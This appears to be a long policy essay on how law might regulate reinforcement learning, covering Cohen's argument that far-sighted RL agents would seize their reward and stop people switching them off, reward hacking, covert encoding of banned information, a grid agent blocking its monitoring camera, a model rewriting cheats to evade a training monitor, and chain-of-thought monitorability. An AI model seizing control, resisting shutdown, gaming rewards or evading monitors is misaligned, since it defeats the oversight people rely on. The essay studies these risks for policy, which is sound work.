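The argument for the ban builds on *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), which examines what an agent can learn from being rewarded. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a cleaning robot whenever a room is tidy. After a thousand tidy rooms and a thousand button presses, the robot could conclude either that tidy rooms earn reward or that button presses do, because both explanations fit everything it has seen. If it tests them by pressing the button itself in an untidy room, it still gets the reward, and nothing it observes can refute the idea that the goal was the reward itself.

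In the interview, Cohen listed the assumptions behind this argument. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world, and it must gather information whenever the benefits outweigh the downsides. It must not rule out in advance that interfering with its reward would benefit it, and experimenting with the reward must not have extreme downsides. The agent must also have some way to take control.

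Once an agent has set its own reward to the maximum, it can only improve its chance of keeping the reward there. People might switch it off, so it has a reason to stop them. The risk of interruption never falls to zero, so the agent can always use more energy to reduce it. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, researchers concluded that a sufficiently advanced RL agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

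Some invented numbers show why the agent's horizon matters. Suppose an agent earns 0.8 units of reward a day by doing its job. Seizing control of the reward would take ten days, during which it earns nothing, and would then bring in 1 unit a day. If the attempt fails, the agent earns nothing more. Over T days, its expected reward is:

doing the job = 0.8 × T

seizing control = p × (T − 10)

Here p is the probability that the attempt succeeds. If p is 0.9, seizing control is the better plan only when T is more than 90 days. Over 30 days, the agent would expect 18 units from seizing control and 24 from doing its job. Over a year, it would expect about 320 from seizing control and 292 from doing its job. If p is 0.8, seizing control is never better, however long the horizon. The incentive therefore appears only when an agent is both far-sighted and capable, and the proposed ban has a condition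 for each.

The *Science* article extends the argument beyond RL. People can interfere with almost any long-term goal, so an agent that plans to achieve one has a reason to deceive them or escape their control, whether or not it was trained with rewards.

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen counts six assumptions in the 2022 paper and argues that the probability of an existential catastrophe of this kind is above 35%. Small doubts about each assumption can lower this figure a lot. If six independent assumptions are each 84% likely, the probability that all are true is about 35%, but if each is 60% likely, it is below 5%.

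### Why testing might not help

A regulator could test whether an agent would seize control by giving it a real opportunity, but the agent might succeed. A fake opportunity is safer, but a capable agent may recognize that it is fake. The article's press release, *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), describes testing such an agent as likely to be "either dangerous or uninformative".

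Cohen expects fake opportunities to work well for a while, because they will fool agents that can't recognise them. Researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that the method works. It would then fail on the first agent able to recognise that it was being tested.

Models already recognise some tests, but tests still reveal a lot. Anthropic and OpenAI learned about some of their agents' worst behaviour in 2026 from security tests that went wrong. Cohen would reply that those agents weren't yet good enough at hiding it. This makes his premise hard to check, because the evidence that could refute it would have to come from agents he thinks nobody should build.

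The case for a ban doesn't require every long-term planning agent to be dangerous. Cohen accepts that some would be "not only benign but magnificent", but argues that nobody knows how to build one or tell it apart from the others. He would relax the ban once researchers had worked that out.

### How the ban would work

Since regulators could not rely on an agent's behaviour in tests, they would infer its capability from the resources used to train it. They would first list the capabilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimate what resources and training could produce them. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) quotes the resulting standard, under which a system counts as "dangerously capable" if its developer used enough resources that the system could have those capabilities, so a regulator would not have to show that it actually has them.

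Osogami points out that training compute is the only specific measure of resources in the article, which doesn't set an amount. Cohen was equally imprecise in the interview, suggesting a threshold between the 10^20s and the 10^30s.

Cohen and colleagues would enforce the ban on these agents with mandatory reporting and production controls. The controls would cover the resources needed for training, so a regulator could step in before an agent existed. To stop development abroad, Cohen suggests that the United States could restrict other countries' access to those resources, or sign treaties with those countries and verify compliance. If a full ban proved politically impossible, he would settle for export controls on hardware and more openness about companies' safety tests in the meantime.

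The ban therefore depends on both how an agent is trained and how much compute the training uses. Suppose a legislature set the limit at 10^26 operations, and a company planned to train an agent to run an online shop through a simulated year, choosing its suppliers, prices and advertising. The company would use RL to reward the agent for the money in the shop's account on the last day, and training would take 3×10^26 operations. The ban would apply because the company is designing the agent to choose plans for their results over a year and the training exceeds the limit.

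A second company uses the same 3×10^26 operations to train a model on records of how people have run online shops. The model learns to predict what a human shopkeeper would do next and is not rewarded for profit. Cohen's ban would exempt this model because it purely imitates people, and he expects even a very capable imitator to behave roughly as a person would. A threshold based only on compute would treat the two companies alike. The first company could also avoid the ban by cutting its training to 10^24 operations, even if it still used RL over a simulated year.

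Because the ban relies on compute, it inherits the weaknesses of compute thresholds, and they matter more here. Heim and Koessler recommended pairing crude measures with light requirements, but this proposal pairs one with a ban, the most burdensome requirement. Cohen accepts that the ban would cover some harmless agents and doubts that anyone can draw a tight boundary. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 35% could reasonably accept banning some harmless agents, but this would be much harder to justify to someone who puts the risk at one in a million.

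### Do trained models pursue reward?

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, had already rejected the idea that RL naturally produces agents that pursue reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward just strengthens whatever processes in the model led to it. In the weekday task, the model need not think about its score, let alone care about it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin is handling rubbish when the rewards come, so it mostly develops habits for handling rubbish. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot was already having them.

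Suppose the robot later discovers that a button triggers its reward. If it pressed the button, the reward would train it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish. A robot that cares about collecting rubbish therefore has a reason not to press it, much as people avoid an addictive drug because of what it would do to the rest of their lives.

Turner also responds to two more theoretical arguments. The first relies on theorems that guarantee RL will find the behaviour with the highest reward. These theorems hold only if the agent explores thoroughly enough, and an agent that tried every possible action in the real world would soon destroy itself. The second argument is that training selects for high reward and so must produce agents that seek it. Turner replies that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly pursue other things.

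In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a model which works out what will be rewarded tends to outscore one that just tries to do the task, so training should favour the reward-seeking model over time. For example, a grader might wrongly fail honest solutions to 2% of tasks. A model that does every task honestly would then score 98%, while one that also learned what the grader accepts could score 100%, a difference of 100,000 rewards over five million attempts. Christiano thinks a model would learn to care about the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he calls an extremely strong condition.

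Another commenter, Steve Byrnes, took a position in between. He thinks an agent could come to care about the task, the reward or both, depending on what happens early in training, so he would say only that an RL agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

Later evidence partly supports Christiano. Højmark and colleagues found that, as RL went on, o3 increasingly did what it believed its grader would reward. Both this behaviour and special-casing a set of tests are still far from taking over the grading system. Turner was also writing mainly about agents that start RL with very little knowledge, and he noted that he had not analysed pretrained language models. These models have been trained on text about rewards and graders before RL begins, so they may already have the kind of thoughts that RL would need to strengthen.

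Even if Turner is right, an agent may still want to control the button. His colleague Quintin Pope remarks in Turner's essay that an AI would probably want this to stop anyone from changing its values. So Turner's objection weakens the argument about reward more than the broader argument about long-term planning, which requires only an agent with a lasting goal that people could frustrate. But supporters of the ban then need experiments to show that RL on long tasks gives models lasting goals, because this doesn't follow from the definition of RL.

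### Does staying close to human text keep a model safe?

Another objection is that the agents in the argument look very different from today's language models. Developers start with a model that predicts human text, and during RL they commonly penalise it for moving too far from those predictions. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / β(a))

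Here π(a) is the probability that the RL-trained model takes action a, β(a) is the probability that the original model takes it, and the sum covers all possible actions. If the original model would take an action one time in 1,000 and the new model always takes it, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If the original model would never take that action, the divergence is infinite. A limit on KL should therefore rule out any action that the original model would never take.

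*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this protection is weaker than it looks, because the limit keeps a model close to a *prediction* of human behaviour. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor is uncertain what people would do, so it gives some probability to actions no person would take. RL can then make those actions common. The paper's proof concerns an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program and favours short ones. The proof works roughly as follows.

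1. Take any program that predicts how people behave.
2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and after that predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
3. If the event and the goal are simple to describe, the second program is only slightly longer, so the predictor gives it only slightly less weight.
4. No amount of past data can show that the second program is wrong, because the two programs have agreed about everything so far.
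5. An RL agent can therefore behave normally until the event, then switch to pursuing reward at a limited cost in KL.

If the second program is 20 bits longer, its weight is about a millionth of the first program's. The switch adds at most about 14 units of KL over the agent's whole lifetime, because once the agent has switched, the predictor assigns high probability to it continuing in the same way. More training data helps very little, since simple but unprecedented events keep occurring. The paper cites self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

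The researchers also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a student, and an RL agent built on the same model played the teacher. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive, and it had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for each conversation. With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the scoring software rated silence as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward.

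The agent used much of its budget at the start to establish the silence, and needed little more to maintain it. A budget of 10 allows behaviour that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that real teachers fall silent in this way even that often. When they used another language model to compare transcripts, it rated the original teacher above the trained one 85% of the time with the smaller budget and 89% with the larger. Longer conversations didn't reduce the problem, because they left more time for silence.

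The teacher's rudeness in the experiment was far from catastrophic, and the researchers say their models were too weak to test the theorem directly. The theorem also assumes a predictor that nobody could build. Still, the proof and the experiment together show that limiting KL divergence does not guarantee that a model behaves like the people it learned from. The paper proposes a more cautious predictor that asks for human help when it is unsure, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

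Cohen would exempt imitators. In a September 2024 interview, he called chatbots an "unholy hybrid" whose strength came mostly from imitating people, because the RL used on them was not very good. By early 2026, however, Cursor was using more compute for later training than for pretraining, so the hybrid's reliance on imitation offers less reassurance than it did.

### The cost of a ban has grown

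In April 2024, Cohen and colleagues did not believe any existing AI system was capable enough to pose an existential danger, and they said it was very difficult to predict when one would be. A ban then would have taken few products, if any, off the market.

The commercial stakes have since risen. METR reported in its 2025 *AI action plan comment* that the tasks AI systems could handle had grown more than a hundredfold in length in five years, from a few seconds to over 30 minutes, measured by how long an expert would take. METR calculated that systems would be able to do month-long tasks within another five years if the trend continued. In 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo still counted this trend among the strongest signs of rapid progress, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a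 skilled person a day or more.

Companies have deliberately pursued long-horizon agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Cohen and others, notes that much research aims to extend how far ahead advanced AI systems can plan. A ban on training agents for long tasks would now threaten products that companies sell, and the cost of a ban will grow as those products improve.

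However, METR's measure differs from a planning horizon. A model that does a month's worth of human work in an afternoon may plan no further ahead than that afternoon. Whether an agent would gain from seizing control depends on the period over which it expects to collect reward, and a coding agent's reward usually depends on whether the code works at the end of the session. A ban limited to agents trained on results over months or years would exempt most coding agents and be easier to justify by the argument about reward.

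The growing market for agents would probably not reassure Bengio and colleagues. They expect any AI plan to take control of humanity to be complex and take a long time, so the ability to carry out long tasks, which customers are paying for, also makes such a plan possible. If they are right, a ban will become both more expensive and more necessary as the market grows.

### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

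Osogami, a researcher at IBM, shares these worries about long-term planning agents but would regulate what an agent does instead of how its developer trained it. Much of an agent's ability comes from computation it performs while working, which training thresholds don't count. Osogami also sees problems with counting that computation, because several people can run copies of an agent in parallel, the agent can store results and reuse them later, and further training can teach it to reach the same answer with much less thinking.

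He proposes a limit on the number of actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of 49 actions carry very low risk, a regulator can allow 50. The developer would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Actions with no outside effect, such as writing out a line of reasoning, need not count toward the limit.

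For example, a bookkeeping agent might have permission to read invoices, email suppliers and prepare payments. After 50 actions, it would have to stop until an accountant had checked its work. Osogami intends this approach to slow the growth of autonomy.

The evidence would always be limited, because the number of possible action sequences grows so quickly with their length. An agent with 20 permitted actions can combine them in about ten trillion sequences of ten. Most of the evidence would also come from watching how agents behave, which Cohen thinks regulators can't trust. Osogami himself notes that an agent might behave well only until a certain date. A cap at least limits how much the agent could do before someone checked, provided the person checking understood what it had done.

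Agents that can run code are harder to deal with because a single action can start a program that does thousands of things. Osogami would permit only actions that are individually safe, and he considers an agent unfit for release if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure this. Applied strictly, that standard would rule out most coding agents, because they run whatever code they write. His proposal could then disrupt the market as much as a ban on training.

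Several agents could also share a task so that each stays below its limit. Osogami would count their actions together, but he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. He suggests building agents to track their own actions and shut down at the limit, with legal penalties for companies that evade the rule. He leaves open how to make sure that an agent really stops.

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* proposes a milder version of this approach. Companies would have to register advanced agents with the federal government before release and state what each agent can do, where it can operate and how they tested it. The government's cybersecurity agency could suspend dangerous agents, and a professional would have to be involved when an agent recommended something that could endanger life or move large sums of money.

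### Limiting agency itself

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to measure how agentic a model is, separately from its intelligence. They divide agency into three parts. Preference rigidity is how consistently a model keeps its preferences across tasks, independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking people for guidance, and goal persistence is how hard it keeps trying when it meets obstacles.

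Boddy and Joseph propose measuring each trait with a linear probe on the model's internal activity. A second probe would find a direction in that activity that raises or lowers the trait, and software would shift the activity along that direction until the first probe measured the desired level. An operator could set each trait with a slider from −1 to 1. For critical infrastructure, they suggest low rigidity and independence but high persistence, so that the system is reliable without acting too much on its own.

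Regulators could use the measurements to require tests before release, set limits that vary by industry or set a single limit for all models. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher scores. Unlike a ban on long-horizon RL, these approaches would apply equally to models that became persistent through distillation or supervised fine-tuning.

Boddy and Joseph present their claim that probes can measure and control agency as a hypothesis, and they have not tested it. The probes that Heidari and colleagues used to detect whether models could tell tests from real use were well short of perfect, and a legal ceiling would need something far more reliable. Anyone with full access to a model could also turn the sliders back up. Customers may object to losing persistence, since an agent that gives up at the first obstacle is not much use.

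Limits on what agents do after release also come too late to address some of the risk. OpenAI's models took control of an internal software system while the company was still training them. A rule on training could have prevented that, but a rule on released products could have done so only if it also covered a company's use of its own unreleased models.

### What a ban would leave open

Bengio and colleagues propose a different kind of system called Scientist AI. Boddy and Joseph summarise it as a system that would explain the world from observations but never act to please people or pursue ideals of its own. Someone could ask it why a bridge had collapsed or whether a new drug was likely to work, and then decide what to do about the answer. Its designers hope it could help with scientific research and protect people against misaligned agents, which they expect companies to keep building.

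A ban on long-term planning agents would allow such a system, since it would not choose plans by how well they served a goal. The ban would also allow models that imitate people, in which Cohen sees considerable potential. He thinks many imitators working together and checking one another's work would resemble a human organisation.

Someone could still turn a non-agentic system into an agent. A short program could repeatedly query a Scientist AI for the action that would most increase a company's profits over the next ten years, carry out that action and feed the result back. The combined system would choose plans for their long-term effects, even though nobody had trained any part of it with RL. The *Science* article's definition could cover this system, because it refers to what an algorithm is designed to do. But records of how the Scientist AI was trained would not show that it was being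 used this way, so a regulator would also need to know what people had built around the model.

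## Could rules favour safer forms of reinforcement learning?

A ban on long-term planning agents would leave most RL legal. Legislators could still try to make the remaining RL safer by regulating how developers score a model's attempts, what they document and how they check their RL environments. Such rules would target the quality of the rewards, but regulators would have to know which RL practices are safer.

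### Scoring the steps

Some safety researchers supported process-based supervision, which scores the steps a model takes instead of the result, well before the first reasoning models. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared it with outcome rewards on maths word problems. When they added RL on the final answer to a model fine-tuned on worked solutions, the model got more answers right. Its reasoning contained slightly more errors, although that increase could have been due to chance.

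A year later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported that process supervision also gave better results, so developers could use the method the researchers considered safer without sacrificing performance. They didn't know whether this would hold outside mathematics. In an early statement of its views on safety, Anthropic suggested that limiting training to process-oriented learning might be the simplest way to address many problems. It argued that people reward only steps they can follow, and can penalise a step that deceives someone or acquires resources for no good reason.

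Mathematics suits this approach because a reader can usually tell whether a line of working is correct without seeing the rest. But in a long task with tools, the value of a step may depend on what the model does a hundred steps later, so the overseer has to guess that value.

### Rewarding foresight without rewarding results

Google DeepMind's MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is designed for tasks with several steps. In ordinary RL, an action gets credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow:

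credit for step i = rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA replaces everything after the first term with an overseer's judgement:

credit for step i = rᵢ + aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the overseer's approval, given without seeing how the task turns out.

Suppose a model has to write its own tests for the weekday function and then write the function. In this invented example, an overseer gives 0.7 for very easy tests and 0.8 for thorough ones. The function then earns 1.0 on the easy tests but 0.6 on the thorough ones. With γ at 1, ordinary RL credits the first step with 1.7 for easy tests and 1.4 for thorough ones, so the model learns to write easy tests. Under MONA the credits are 0.7 and 0.8, so the model learns to write thorough tests. The overseer has to rate easy tests at least slightly lower, but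 doesn't have to realise that they are a way of cheating.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a coding experiment of this kind with a small Gemini model. The MONA-trained model earned less of the reward the researchers measured, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

Their second experiment used invented loan applications. The applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model had to rewrite each application without the nationality, then decide using only the rewritten version, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary RL, the model learned to convey the nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's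 decisions changed, but the MONA-trained model's did not. The MONA-trained model scored about as well as a model could without knowing the nationality.

The third experiment was a simple grid game in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole, but the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended.

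These results are encouraging but come from very small settings. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and in the coding experiment the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that RL had something to improve.

The coding result also depended on the overseer. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan asked Lindner, one of the researchers, why the model didn't write easy tests anyway, since easy tests can be correct. Lindner replied that the language model grading the tests probably gave higher scores to more comprehensive ones, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't tried a grader that scored correctness alone. He expects human overseers to have a similar bias, which is plausible, but MONA helps little when good and bad plans look equally good to the overseer.

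Filan also raised an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo that an overseer who imagines how a plan will turn out can get it wrong. For example, an overseer judging the first paragraph of a book might approve it because the book will sell, without noticing that the book will be propaganda.

### What a rule based on MONA would cost

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. A model that special-cases the tests in the weekday task does all its cheating in the step where it writes the function. Farquhar and colleagues sometimes saw this and discouraged it with a penalty for long programs. They argue that overseers can detect one-step cheating more easily than multi-step cheating, if the steps are short enough to judge.

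A MONA-trained model may also miss good strategies that people don't understand. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it a low rating. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think better monitoring is enough. They think it could be useful sooner if a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust its monitor to find them.

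If a legislature did want to use the idea, it could let a regulator limit how many steps of later rewards count towards an action. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version between MONA and ordinary RL, in which an action gets credit for rewards over a fixed number of further steps, plus an approval for what comes after. In the grid game, increasing that number made cheating more likely but generally improved performance, so the regulator would have to weigh the risk of cheating against performance.

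The rule would also have to specify where approvals may come from. In one variant of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the resulting score as the approval. The model being trained went back to conveying nationality through its tone. A developer could therefore claim to score every step while still training on outcomes, unless the law barred developers from using information about outcomes to set approvals.

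Approvals also take a lot of time. If DeepSeek had scored 50 steps in each of the five million attempts it used for its first reasoning model, it would have needed 250 million judgements. At one minute each, that is more than 2,000 years of full-time work. In practice another AI model would do nearly all the judging, and the rule would be only as good as that model's judgement. A general requirement to use MONA would be hard to justify when its inventors don't yet recommend it, although a requirement for a few especially dangerous kinds of training task might be reasonable.

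### Leaving the chain of thought out of the reward

When a model writes out its reasoning, a monitor can check it for signs of cheating. Many researchers want developers to avoid rewarding or penalising this reasoning during training. OpenAI explains that models can otherwise learn to hide their intentions while continuing to misbehave. Developers can still read the reasoning and use what they learn, for example to fix a training environment.

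The best-known statement of this concern is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025). Its contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, and its endorsers included Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. They were speaking for themselves, not their employers. In January 2026 an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, published its own *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which advises developers, "all else equal", to prefer not to train chains of thought to look nice.

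Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train a model or whether to release it. Neither document proposes a ban, and both allow exceptions, partly because process-based supervision conflicts with the norm when an overseer scores every line of a model's reasoning. Scoring only actions, such as commands or messages to customers, would avoid the conflict, so a law that encouraged process-based supervision would have to specify which text an overseer may score.

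Companies that accept the norm have repeatedly broken it by accident. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had given the software that calculates the reward access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's RL attempts. Most involved office work or operating a computer through its screen, and a few involved science and engineering. The company was unsure how much this had affected the model's reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists earlier cases. The figure for the newest models comes from the trading platform Webull's summary of a later Anthropic report.

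| Claude models | What happened | Share of training attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Unclear priorities about whether to avoid it | Not given |
| Opus 4.6 | Technical error, mostly near the end of training | Under 0.01% |
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | A separate technical error | About 8% for Mythos Preview |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Leak into reward calculations | At least 2.7% |

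Anthropic's new controls aim to bring the share below 0.1%. Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI staff later reported that OpenAI had also accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines that accident.

According to Redwood Research, someone who examined what the reward software received in 100 random attempts would probably have found the larger leak. If 8% of attempts are affected, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one, but if 0.01% are affected, the chance is only about 1%. Redwood Research also suggests changing only the chain of thought in a recorded attempt and checking whether the score changes. It estimates that a reliable process for catching the fault before training would have taken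 one person a couple of weeks. That is little work for a company of Anthropic's size, though Redwood Research adds that Anthropic didn't rely heavily on readable reasoning in its safety case and took more care over the parts that mattered more to it.

Even with perfect compliance, training would still put some pressure on a model's reasoning. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answers, so rewarding polished answers can also change the reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that this spillover has done more than the accidents to make Claude models reveal less in their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues say that a great deal of outcome-based RL might also make reasoning drift away from readable English, because the reward doesn't depend on whether people can understand it.

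A change in a model's architecture can also reduce how much of its reasoning it writes down without breaking the norm. Kahn (2026) reports that part of OpenAI's Astra model uses recurrent depth, a method that sends information through some of the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more reasoning before it writes its next token. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, one of Korbak's co-authors, responded to the controversy by warning against "a race into unmonitorability", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). A rule that covered only rewards would not have applied to this design choice. The Frontier Model Forum's advice covers it because the Forum also asks developers to prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning.

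For this reason, several proposals focus on whether others can monitor a model, regardless of what caused the problem. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers let outsiders examine chains of thought and publish four measures: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well a monitor detects misbehaviour, and how much the reasoning helps the monitor do so. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishes all four. In September 2026, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* called for companies to share evidence on how architecture and training method affect monitoring.

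### Documenting the choices behind a reward

The Reward Reports proposed in 2022 would require developers to explain their training choices but would not restrict those choices. Gilbert and colleagues group the risks of RL under four design decisions: how far ahead the system plans, what it earns rewards for, what information it receives and whether several agents learn together. The invented entries below show what a report on a coding agent might contain.

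| Decision | Entry in the report |
|---|---|
| Horizon | An attempt ends after 200 actions, and nothing later affects the reward |
| Reward | One point if all hidden tests pass, with no credit for the content of the reasoning |
| Information | The agent can read the project's files but not the tests or the scoring code |
| Several agents | Up to 50 agents work at once and cannot exchange messages |

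The last entry might have been useful at OpenAI, where models used an internal software system to pass messages to one another. Gilbert and colleagues want outside auditors to be able to check the reports and the public to challenge them in court. They expect the main readers to be trade regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups. Eventually, they would like public authorities to certify designers of algorithms for safety-critical uses, much as they certify civil engineers.

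Their proposal came before developers trained language models on thousands of RL environments. If a company had 3,000 environments and each report took two hours, the first set would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. A frontier company could afford that, but it would also have to update the reports whenever it changed an environment. Writing one report for each family of similar environments would take less work but would be less likely to reveal a fault in a single task.

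A more serious weakness is that a report describes what the designers intended, so it is better for finding bad decisions than software errors. Before Anthropic discovered its error, it could have honestly written that its rewards ignored the chain of thought, but this would have been wrong for 8% of attempts.

### Standards for RL environments

A minimum standard would deal with faulty software more directly by requiring developers to test each environment before using it. Anthropic's internal rules show what such a standard might contain. After its month-long freeze in April 2026, Anthropic required rewards and environments to meet an agreed specification, and every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training.

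The company has also published practices for outside organisations that run security tests on its models. It asks them to confirm that a task has a solution and to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the setting that may turn out to be false. Both practices would make sense for training too, and an inspector could check them fairly easily.

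Other checks require more judgement. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for environments in which the model could get more reward by acquiring resources or influence, or by pursuing goals that reached far beyond the task. None scored highly. The company admits that it hasn't measured how well the main checks it runs before training work, and that they missed some faulty environments.

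Anthropic has tested the monitor it uses during training. For about 90% of a set of known reward hacks, the monitor detected the hack often enough to rate it as a severe problem. It sometimes missed cases where the model did only the part of the task that would affect its score, or fooled a grader by confidently stating a wrong answer. When Mythos Preview rewrote examples of cheating to make them harder to detect, a single attempt never brought a case below the threshold for a severe problem. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, it succeeded in about 40% of cases. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train models against the monitor.

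If a developer had 300 faulty environments and a check that found nine in ten of them, 30 would remain. Almost every developer would therefore break a law that required every environment to be free of faults. A more realistic law would require developers to carry out specified checks, keep the results and repair the faults they find. It could also require them to respond when something goes wrong during training. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has introduced tools that alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time.

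Some critics doubt that repairing environments would be enough. A model that never gets a chance to cheat in training may behave well there without learning to refrain when it could cheat, and real work will offer plenty of chances. Others compare the problem to policing, and argue that developers need only catch cheating often enough that it brings less reward on average than doing the task properly. That requires a reliable monitor, since any cheating it misses is still rewarded.

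Anthropic's approach with Mythos Preview partly answers both concerns. Anthropic added training environments that tempted the model to gain unauthorised access or take destructive shortcuts, and rewarded it only for avoiding such behaviour. The model got no reward for finishing the task, so it had no incentive to misbehave more discreetly. In some environments the misconduct had already happened, and the model learned to admit it and avoid making things worse. A standard could require this kind of training as well as the removal of faults. Testing the finished model is no substitute, since Anthropic found that its pre-release audits had not revealed the problems behind the summer's incidents.

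### Did developers abandon an earlier safety norm?

The history of process-based training is a reason to doubt that developers will keep to any safer method that reduces performance. Despite earlier enthusiasm for scoring individual reasoning steps, by 2025 they were training their leading reasoning models mainly on outcomes, which worked better. Outcome-based RL also hadn't yet produced the unreadable reasoning that supporters of process-based training had feared. It did cause plenty of cheating, but the cheating was often obvious from the chain of thought.

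Safety researchers disagree about what this history means. On one reading, developers had an informal limit against outcome-based training and abandoned it once such training was useful and posed no immediate danger. They would then probably also abandon the norm against training on chains of thought if doing so became valuable enough.

Others who followed these debates remember no such line. Many people at OpenAI preferred outcome rewards on safety grounds, because scoring the steps would put pressure on the chain of thought. At Google DeepMind, perhaps five to ten people out of thousands favoured process-based training for safety reasons. Anthropic had publicly endorsed process-based training, but it is unclear how much this influenced the way it trained its models. On this account, the norm on chains of thought has much wider support than process-based training ever had, so what happened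 to process-based training is a poor guide to the norm's future.

Some supporters of process-based training never objected to outcome rewards for short tasks whose answers a program can check. They worried about long tasks with no clear measure of success, and in 2025 they thought it was an open question how developers would train models for those.

The published statements fit the second reading better. The DeepMind and OpenAI papers reported research results, and Anthropic described a promising path without committing to it. But the first reading is right about the incentives, because developers gave up little by preferring process-based training while it also seemed to produce better results. Both companies treated their accidents as mistakes, so the accidents don't show that the newer norm is collapsing. The norm will face a harder test if a developer finds that breaking it makes a model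 much more capable.

### Would a law work better?

A legal duty not to train on chains of thought would help most by reducing competitive pressure. If such training let a coding agent complete 5% more tasks, a company that refused to use it would lose customers to a company that did. A law that bound both would remove that disadvantage, at least within its jurisdiction. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, examines how governments and companies might respond to such pressure. One of the three wrote in *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* that the risk of such policies backfiring seemed real, and that the case for them looked less clear than when the project began. That case depends largely on how much performance developers would give up, which nobody has measured well.

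A law may lock in the wrong training method. Korbak and colleagues warn that firm commitments to protect chains of thought in their present form could block kinds of process supervision that make models safer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, published in 2023, scoring a model's reasoning looked like the safer choice, but two years later many of the field's leading researchers were advising caution about it. A law passed in 2023 might have required it. Regulators could revise detailed rules faster than legislators could, but California's legislature refused to let the Attorney General adjust even the compute threshold in SB 53.

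Reporting duties are less likely to become outdated, and Europe already has something close to one. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must send the AI Office a report by the time a model goes on the market. The report covers the model's evaluations and safety measures and includes five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. TNW presents this as a more formal version of the reporting that Korbak and colleagues requested. However, these samples reveal little about reasoning that a model never wrote down.

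A simple ban on training on chains of thought would also not have prevented the leaks at Anthropic and OpenAI, because neither company meant to do it. A requirement to test for leaks before each training run might have caught them. Anthropic found and published most of its own errors, and a fine for every leak would give companies a reason not to look for them. Legislators could instead penalise a company for skipping the test or concealing the result.

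## Where would a law draw the line around reinforcement learning?

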